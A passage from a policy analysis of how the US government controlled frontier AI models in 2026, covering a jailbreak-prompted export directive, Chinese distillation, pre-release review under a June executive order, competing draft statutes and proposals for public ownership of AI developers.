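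Officials could reply that they were worried about what the jailbreak might lead to. Even a breach that exposes nothing dangerous may be a reason to check the remaining safeguards. Anthropic's answer is that its classifiers normally block a wide margin of harmless requests, and that the jailbreak got only into that margin. The government's own testers seem to have agreed. Kessler said that the directive rested on an evaluation of the risks and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce, does such evaluations. By Anthropic's account, researchers from the same center tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

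The directive's coverage of Mythos 5 is even harder to explain. The jailbreak let Fable 5 users do a little of what Mythos 5 users were already allowed to do. Suspending Mythos 5 closed no gap in safeguards, and it took a defensive tool away from organizations that Anthropic had vetted. Officials may have distrusted the vetting, particularly of foreign partners, but they could have asked for the list of partners before suspending access for all of them.

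The disagreement over principle is smaller than the dispute suggests. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues had recommended that the government decide in advance what would trigger an emergency response, and one of their scenarios was a publicly released model whose users find a way around its safeguards. After the directive, Anthropic, Amazon and other companies began drafting a scale that scores jailbreaks on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easily they can be turned into a real attack or discovered by others. Amazon's technique would score very low for what it adds. The companies have an interest in low scores, so the government would need to do its own scoring, but even a rough scale would have given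 officials an option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

### Copying a model through its answers

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, spread their requests over many providers, and used a gray market of proxies to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of this.

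If the accusation is correct, it is good evidence that developers can't keep their models' abilities from adversaries. American developers had forbidden this in their terms of use, had geographic restrictions, and had a strong commercial reason to enforce both, but they still failed to prevent it for most of two years.

It's less clear that the state could have done better. A license requirement for foreign persons doesn't stop a company that is already hiding where its requests come from. The agencies responded by recommending protective measures to the developers, which treats them as best placed to act. Officials have also considered restricting Chinese open models in retaliation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. That might punish the copying, but it wouldn't take any ability away from the companies that did it.

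Much of the harm the agencies describe is also commercial. They write that distillation shortens development times, lowers costs and threatens American "technological leadership". A Chinese company that improves its model's legal summaries by copying Claude has taken something valuable but not sensitive. The argument from sensitivity applies if the copying also transfers skills in hacking or biology, especially to a model whose weights the company then publishes. That would be a serious leak, and Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 would not apply to the copy.

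### The weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They also said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards don't share them.

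This resembles the patent secrecy system, except that the developers did the patent office's work themselves. Nobody is known to have ordered them to keep quiet. Anthropic had not kept all its research of this kind secret. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Those attacks affected no system in use. Anthropic thus withheld only the findings that could do harm, roughly as one would want an official to do.

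The case is strong evidence against the claim that developers will not protect dangerous knowledge. But a company gives up very little by keeping a proof secret, whereas keeping Fable 5 off the market would have meant giving up a product. Both companies had also seen in June what the government could do to a developer it considered careless. Because the companies are not publishing the dates of their discoveries, outsiders can't check how soon "promptly" was.

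The discovery also shows that secrecy may not last long. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third can too, and the statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". A government order to keep the findings secret would not have stopped others from making the same discovery. The better protection is to replace the weak cryptography before someone else finds the flaws, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. The state can help mainly by getting everyone else to switch quickly.

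### Where restriction conflicts with readiness

The two national security arguments are compatible as long as the state can give the armed forces a model and deny it to everyone else. The June 26 annex was an attempt to do this, and so in a way is Claude Gov. But on June 12 the government restricted the newest models so broadly that Americans lost access too. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) cites a report that the June 26 letter let government agencies use Mythos 5, which suggests that they had gone without it for two weeks. Hegseth had demanded the newest models within 30 days of release, yet he celebrated the June 12 directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

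Lists of trusted users also leave out most of the people who need protection. In August, more than 100 companies warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical services had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signers sell defenses against such attacks, but the warning fits the evidence on what the models can do. A large bank may get onto a list, but a small town's waterworks probably won't, even though a nearby military base may depend on its water.

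The military readiness and sensitive technology arguments also lead to opposite demands on a model's safeguards. The Commerce Department got a classifier that makes Fable 5 refuse more often, while the Pentagon has complained that Claude refuses too much. Separate versions can solve this for soldiers on classified networks, but not for the many contractors who use the ordinary commercial model to write military software.

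Strict controls can also hurt the next model. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees from the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government, and would make it hard to recruit foreign talent later. Such controls can hinder testing by allies too. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and under the June 12 letter Anthropic would have needed a license to let the institute's British staff continue.

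## Government review before a model is released

The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 three days after its launch, so Anthropic had to cut off existing customers. If officials review a model before launch, they can raise concerns before anyone depends on it. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up this kind of review and called it voluntary, but within weeks critics on both the left and the right were calling it a licensing system.

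### What makes a review voluntary

A license is permission that the law requires, and the state can fine or stop a company that goes ahead without one. A company that declines a voluntary agreement loses only what the agreement would have given it. De facto licensing is voluntary on paper, but in practice companies do not release a model without the government's approval.

Whether a review is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that declines it. Suppose a city offers restaurants a free hygiene inspection and a sticker for the window. If a restaurant that refuses only goes without the sticker, the inspection is voluntary. But if the city then closes that restaurant under a fire code it has never enforced before, the other restaurants will accept the inspection because it has become compulsory.

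A closure after a refusal doesn't settle the matter, though, because the restaurant may have had rats, and the city would then have closed it even if the owner had let the inspectors in. Settling it requires knowing whether the government acted because of the danger or because of the refusal, which is hard to tell if it doesn't give its reasons.

The agreements developers had before June look voluntary by this test. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) only on May 5, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026). They had already released many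 models by then, apparently without trouble from the government.

### What the June 2026 order provides

The White House order covers only models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold on a classified benchmark. Before deciding that a model qualifies, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The review would apparently not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens if its hacking abilities fell below the threshold.

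A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not limit how long these partners may have the model before the public does, so the wait before a public launch can be longer than 30 days. An earlier version of the order would have allowed 90 days for the government's review. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the White House postponed a signing planned for May 21 because of worries about American competitiveness, and that the final version shortened the review period to up to 30 days.

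The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, although its center, CAISI, had been doing the testing. This moved review toward agencies that publish much less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order.

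In return, companies get protection for their trade secrets, rules on how the government may use the model, some of the test results and a say in who gets early access. They don't get an approval, and no provision in the order clears a model after 30 days or rules out later action against it by officials.

The order's disclaimer is also narrower than it appears. It says that nothing "in this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which means only that the order itself doesn't create one. Another provision preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic. An essay in Just Security makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the order builds the benchmark a mandatory system would need without making the system mandatory.

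### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners on June 26, two weeks after the directive against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request.

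OpenAI's accounts of who chose the partners differ. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. But Altman told his staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Altman's account would mean that officials could veto individual partners, not just see who they were. Twelve days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

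OpenAI didn't decline, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", and that it went along because doing so seemed the best path to broader availability. A company that expected no consequences would more likely have launched as planned. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees the directive against Anthropic as the implicit threat.

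That example fits imperfectly because, by the government's account, Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model, rather than refused to let officials test one. The directive shows what can follow a disagreement about danger, but not what happens to a developer that denies officials access to its model until launch. Still, GPT-5.6 stayed off the open market until officials agreed, which is de facto licensing. The officials were also improvising, since the framework required by the order did not exist yet.

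The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and went over it with companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get those details. In September the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) found that they revealed very little. In November the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

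Outsiders therefore can't apply the test to anything that has happened since August. They don't know which models went through the review, how long it took, or whether any developer refused. It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. The answer would presumably matter to Britain's AI Security Institute.

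### What officials can do with an early look

The first benefit is early warning. The NSA knows what foreign hackers can already do, so it can judge better than a developer how much a new model would add to their abilities. It would also have a record of how earlier models performed. When officials heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June, they apparently had no such comparison, and Anthropic showed them that older models could find the same flaws. With a benchmark, officials might have learned this within a day or two.

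Early review also gives time to fix security flaws. If tests show that a model can break into a common system for hospital records, the system's maker can repair it before criminals get the model. The order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check such flaws, decide which are most urgent and distribute the repairs. But 30 days is not long, since the maker may need a week to write a patch and some hospitals will take months to install it.

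Defenders can also use the model itself before attackers do. The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models "where appropriate". On paper, that addresses the worry that only large firms get onto the lists of trusted users. But the GPT-5.6 preview had only about 20 partners, so it can't have reached many of these smaller organizations.

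The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the threshold leaves out too many models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details about models together in federal systems may attract hackers. Developers can also give early warning without any review, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they told the government about the weaknesses in cryptography that they announced in December. That worked because both companies understood what they had found, but a review is most useful for dangers that a developer has missed or would rather not look for.

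### Secrecy, appeals and favoritism

*What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, states, "Nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed." According to the essay, even the administration didn't seem to know what would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret. Publishing a test would show foreign spies which abilities the NSA worries about, and a developer could train its model to do badly on it. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules of the review. It's hard to see how a hacker would benefit from knowing the deadlines or who makes the decision. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the government won't disclose the criteria, the companies covered, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any outcome.

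A company that dislikes the outcome also cannot appeal it. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that it bypasses both ordinary rulemaking and the courts. The government can reply that nobody needs to appeal advice they are free to ignore, but this holds only if the review is voluntary. If OpenAI had wanted to contest the request about GPT-5.6 in court, its only evidence might have been a conversation. A threat to use the Defense Production Act poses the same problem.

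Secret rules also leave room for favoritism. Smaller developers were not at the August briefing, and critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) said Washington may be deciding who gets a head start. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that these developers also have to decide whether to join a framework they haven't read. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while a rival in which the president's family has invested releases its own.

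Nobody has shown that anything like those hypothetical cases has happened. Someone has to choose the first users, and a developer choosing alone may favor its best customers. A government has more reason to consider users such as a small town's waterworks. But this government was in court against one of the developers whose models it reviews, so it can't expect much trust. It could address most of the suspicion by publishing the names of the trusted partners and a sentence on why it chose each one.

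### Delay, and what else the government does with the model

OpenAI complained that limited access keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* estimates that a product cycle lasts less than 90 days, so a 30-day delay could take up more than a third of the time before the next model arrives.

The review doesn't have to delay the launch by that much, though, because developers spend weeks on their own final tests and the government can test at the same time. A short delay also does less harm than an attack that nobody can undo. These arguments support a review with a fixed end better than they support the trusted-partner stage, which under the order can go on for as long as officials keep asking.

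The objection about offensive use is harder to answer. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. The Congressional Research Service describes the review as time for agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. An agency that gets a powerful hacking model a month before everyone else can find flaws nobody else knows about, and each flaw is useful for spying only until someone repairs it. The clearinghouse exists to get flaws repaired, but the order does not require the NSA to pass on everything it finds.

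Defenders of the review can fairly say that spying on adversaries is a legitimate job and that the government already has an interagency process for deciding which flaws to disclose. But a developer that hands over its model for a safety check may not have agreed to help with an intelligence operation. The order allows limits on how the government uses the model, and a developer could ask that any flaws found during the review go to the clearinghouse.

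Early access also serves military readiness. The Pentagon can get new models through the NSA before the public does, which is sooner than Hegseth had asked for. So the government has reasons to want early access even to a model it doesn't consider particularly dangerous.

### Three proposals for a statute

Congress could replace the secret framework with a law. OpenAI published a blueprint for one on the day Trump signed the order. Anthropic circulated a draft bill among congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. The main bill already before Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July. The three proposals differ most over who could stop a dangerous model.

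| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a release | Only the developer | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The commerce secretary |
| On what standard | The developer's own judgment, after a government evaluation | A foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | An imminent catastrophic risk, defined with the same two figures |
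| When a court would come in | Not before release, since the government could not block one | Before the government could block anything | Presumably after the secretary's order, if the company sued |

None of the three would require a developer to get permission for each release, so none is strictly a licensing system. Whether the Constitution would allow such a system is a separate question.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to the June order, but it would make participation a legal duty. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

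The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that such a gate covers only as many models as the center has the capacity to evaluate. If the center could evaluate six models a quarter and developers submitted ten, four would go out unexamined. The proposal would still put some pressure on companies, because releasing a model after the government had published a warning about it would be embarrassing. OpenAI also proposes that federal agencies refuse to use any frontier model that has not passed a recognized evaluation, which would add the government's leverage as a customer. But if a developer were willing to ignore the warning, the law itself would do little to stop the release, and the government would have to fall back on some other power, such as export controls.

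In June, two days before the directive against its own models, Anthropic called on Congress to give the government authority to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). The October draft is much narrower. It covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, and it bars every other agency or official from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would seem to rule out another letter like the one Anthropic received.

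Under the draft, a court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department, and it would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026) reports this in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* and says the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He also criticizes the draft for letting independent evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expects them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

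Requiring the government to go to a judge first is easier to defend than critics acknowledge. Judges can act within days when necessary, and having to explain the danger to one might have prevented the 18-day suspension in June. The word "imminent" seems a bigger problem. If a model could guide a competent biologist through a year's work on a weapon, the danger would be grave and foreseeable, but a judge could reasonably find that it wasn't imminent. By the time it was, the biologist might no longer need the model.

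The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Anthropic had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that federal law should override state law only in a "surgical" way. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said that the draft doesn't contain everything Anthropic wants in law, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

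The FRONTIER Act gives the executive the most power of the three. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. PolicyRisk gives the same figures for a catastrophe, 50 people and $1 billion. The secretary's orders could even reach models that a company uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

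In ordinary times the bill relies on private reviewers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model, and the largest would also need an independent organization to assess whether their safety practices are adequate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. The government would license those organizations rather than the models. Because a reviewer that approved everything could presumably lose its license, the bill avoids the weakness Bullock sees in Anthropic's draft.

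The emergency power would have allowed an order like the June 12 directive, but the order would have had to meet a stated standard and would have applied openly to Americans as well as foreigners. That is better than using export controls. The secretary would still act before a judge looked at the evidence, though, and a developer could lose weeks of sales in the meantime. Congress could combine the two bills by letting the secretary suspend a model at once and requiring a court to confirm the order within, say, ten days.

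The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and another bill may pass first. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, have been drafting a bill that Semafor called the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its text is not public, but Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The senators were close to an agreement when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose their systems' risks to the public, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

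## Public ownership and state-run AI projects

OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would all leave AI companies in private hands, whereas nationalization would not. In debates about AI, people also use "nationalization" for milder arrangements in which the government gets shares but hardly any control, or control but no shares.

### The main arrangements

| Arrangement | What the state owns | What the state can decide |
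|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | The company, or its weights, computers and other essential assets | Everything the previous owners could |
| Minority stake | Less than half of the shares | Very little, unless the shares carry special rights |
| Golden share | Often a single share | It can veto certain decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated facility | The buildings and machines | What work the contractor does there |
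| Central government project | Usually a new laboratory, though companies may take part under contract | What to build, when to stop and who gets the result |
| Soft nationalization | Nothing | Whatever its rules, contracts and informal pressure cover |

The US government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, according to Quartz (2026). It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so it can make money from the shares but can't use them to tell Intel what to produce.

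A golden share gives the government a veto over certain company decisions but hardly any of the profits. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received one share that lets the president block certain plant closures and the transfer of jobs abroad. A similar share in a frontier AI developer could let officials stop it from publishing its models' weights. But the government can't use a veto to make a company supply anything, so a golden share would do much more to control sensitive technology than to improve military readiness.

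The data centers in the Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal could still run private developers' models. A central project would go further by putting the most advanced research under one direction. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests this might not require buying any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could perhaps claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though she notes that people dispute whether this is feasible.

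In soft nationalization, the state gradually gains control of AI companies without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a state that first demands reports and tests, then controls risky releases and who may use a model, and then brings some of the work into secure facilities. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or there is a crisis. The essay argues that soft nationalization is already underway in the United States.

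The term is rather loose. A drug maker needs approval for each product and must admit inspectors, but few people would call it half nationalized. The term fits better when the state, through its demands, effectively decides what a company builds. In June 2026, officials influenced who could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but they don't seem to have decided what Anthropic and OpenAI would train next.

### The case for a government project

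In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. He thought that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AI. He thought companies might join through something like defense contracts, so the project need not involve a formal takeover. He was right that the government would want more control over the companies, but it has not merged them into a single project.

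In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that oligarchs shouldn't control it.

Military readiness and control of sensitive technology together make a better case for public ownership than either does alone. Suppose a model can break into almost any computer system. The military wants it for war, and officials want to keep it from everyone else. The government could secure the military's supply with a contract and ban the model's release, but the company would then have only one customer for a product that cost billions to train. Its investors would rather fund something it can sell widely. A government that owned the laboratory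 could build the model without having to make money from it.

A state project might also be more secure and more cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop well-funded states from stealing model weights. She adds that a single project could set one standard for pausing dangerous work, while competing companies worry that a less careful rival will overtake them. A single project would remove only the domestic pressure, since a Chinese developer could still catch up during a pause.

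In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher compare a US national project with continued private development under light regulation. They rate the risk of misuse by criminals and other malicious actors as low under the project and high under private development, which supports the case for government control of sensitive technology. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as higher under the project. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they work for an institute whose preferred solution is an international halt.

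### Whether control requires ownership

Dees wrote in *A retired general's warning* (April 2026) that America can't fight an AI arms race on technology it doesn't control. One can accept this and still oppose public ownership, because a state usually wants only certain kinds of control. For example, an officer who needs Claude to sort intelligence reports doesn't need to control what Anthropic charges a law firm. Contracts and targeted restrictions can provide most of what the Pentagon and the Commerce Department have asked for, without making officials responsible for the model's other users.

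State ownership adds the power to direct research and give up profits, which matters most for a secret hacking model with only one customer. Even then, the state may not need to own the company. It could pay a private company enough to build the model, as it pays Lockheed Martin to build fighter jets, provided that some company is willing.

People who expect superintelligence soon argue that if officials come to believe a model could decide a war or run most of the economy, they will want control over more than a few uses, and the legal and financial obstacles to a government takeover will seem small to them. This is a plausible prediction about officials, but anyone using it to justify a takeover still has to explain why the state couldn't direct the work through contracts and law.

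The Manhattan Project is a poor model for taking over today's AI companies because it created an industry rather than taking one over. When the US government began the project in 1942, nobody sold plutonium, so the government had no shareholders to compensate or customers to keep supplying. Frontier AI developers already have investors, competitors and huge numbers of users, most of whom want help with everyday tasks such as writing an email. The project is a much better model for a new government laboratory, especially one that builds something no company sells.

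In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to gain control over Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, without taking any shares. The government feared that Nexperia would move important technology and production out of Europe. Its order let the economy minister block or reverse the company's decisions for a year. In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in the company under independent management.

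China responded within days by stopping exports from Nexperia's factories there, which finished most of the company's chips. Carmakers warned of shortages, and some cut production. In November the Dutch minister suspended his order. It had given him power over the company's decisions in the Netherlands without a purchase, but not over the Chinese factories. Owning Nexperia wouldn't have solved this, since the factories would still have been in China. A government that took over an AI company would likewise depend on whoever made the company's chips.

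### How China steers its AI companies

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to nationalize its AI companies because it can already influence them in many other ways. Developers have to register their models and comply with data rules and security reviews. The state also decides what to buy, influences who gets computing power, and gives companies informal guidance. It has pushed state-owned enterprises to invest in computing and to work with other companies on national projects. Private developers in this system keep their owners but have strong reasons to choose projects officials like.

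Beijing also has a reason not to seize its AI companies. The best of them depend on young engineers, on exchanging ideas with researchers abroad, and on competing for customers. A takeover could drive away the people who make a company valuable. The Cairo Review expects that even in a military crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would begin with measures such as tighter licensing, guaranteed state access and limits on foreign use of the models.

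More state influence doesn't necessarily mean more military use. The essay finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American developers openly supply the Pentagon. This comparison calls for some caution because evidence of secret work is hard to find in China.

This kind of influence is also harder to challenge than ownership. A takeover has a date and usually a price, but outsiders may never learn that an official phoned a company to suggest it change its plans. The US government's request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 was somewhat similar. The main difference is that an American company can sue the government and win, as Anthropic did in California.

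### Talk of public stakes in 2026

President Trump has ruled out nationalization but likes the idea of the government owning shares. After the Intel deal, he said of such arrangements, "I'll do more of them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Trump says Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the chipmaker*). On June 5, 2026, he told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies, which he called "a partnership in this revolution". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates and notes that Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar argument days earlier.

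Support for public stakes came from both the left and the right. Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Trump's supporters for accepting government ownership after years of calling Democrats socialists. A draft bill by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

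In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to American sovereign funds, which invest public money (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake in itself that month, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In a September 28 interview, Trump told TIME that he would not nationalize the frontier developers. When asked about taking shares instead, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." The government does not appear to have taken a stake in any of them since.

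Most of this discussion was about money rather than security. Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes his idea and Sanders's as ways for the public to share in AI's profits. Sharing the profits may be a good goal, but a 5 percent holding wouldn't give the military access to a model or protect it from espionage.

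A stake could make officials less willing to restrict a dangerous model. Axios points out that a government with shares gains a financial reason to help the companies grow. If the government owned 5 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, and an export control like the one on Fable 5 lowered the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on paper. Officials might still issue the control, but they would have a new reason to hope the danger was small. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would make officials less tempted to favor one of them, but no less tempted to protect them all from smaller competitors.

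Adam Thierer objects more broadly in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that officials with a share in the companies would choose which businesses and technical approaches deserve support, even though people learn which ones work through competition. He suggests broad taxes or general rules instead. A tax does seem better for sharing profits, because it raises money from every successful company without giving the government a reason to favor any of them.

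### Staff, cost and spies

Nationalization could prompt researchers to quit, as could an order under the Defense Production Act. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer to imagine how a takeover might fail. In this scenario, government pressure leads people to stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors then worry about political risk, and the company can't raise enough money to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats, but by then its models have fallen behind.

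The scenario is invented, and it assumes the company resists. Some evidence supports the underlying claim that success depends on more than money. According to jhallard, as of early 2026 Meta had hired star researchers for pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still had not caught up with the leading American developers. A government project that researchers believed in might keep more of them than a hostile takeover would, though the government would struggle to match that pay.

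The best reply also comes from jhallard, who argues that developers are automating their own research and so may come to depend less on people who can leave. A company with 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one with 15 executives and largely automated research looks more like a defense contractor. On this view, a government that waited could gain control without slowing development nearly as much.

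Buying a majority stake would be expensive for the government even if the owners were willing to sell. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, a bare majority of its shares would have cost about $194 billion, more than 20 times what the government paid for its Intel stake. Axios expects that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be worth trillions, and half of a $3 trillion company would cost $1.5 trillion. Even if the government seized the shares, the Constitution would generally require it to pay for them.

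A government that bought a leading AI company would own an asset it could later sell. But much of the company's value lies in staff and customers who might leave after a takeover. Investors might also respond by selling their shares in other AI companies, which would make it harder for those companies to pay for new models. Starting a state laboratory would probably cost far less than buying a leading company, though the laboratory would begin well behind.

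Critics also worry that a central project would put everything a spy wants in one place, though one target can be safer than several. Suppose five companies have equally good models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights to a foreign state in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41 percent. A well-guarded central project with a 20 percent chance would be safer, but a thief who got into it might take the combined knowledge of all five companies.

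Centralization is harder to defend on grounds of readiness. If one project produced the only frontier model, a technical failure or sabotage could leave the military without a substitute. Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, and it would still be a mistake under public ownership. The need to control sensitive technology may favor building dangerous models in few places, but readiness favors several suppliers, so together the two arguments support a single state project less well than they first seem to.

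### Military and AI power in one executive

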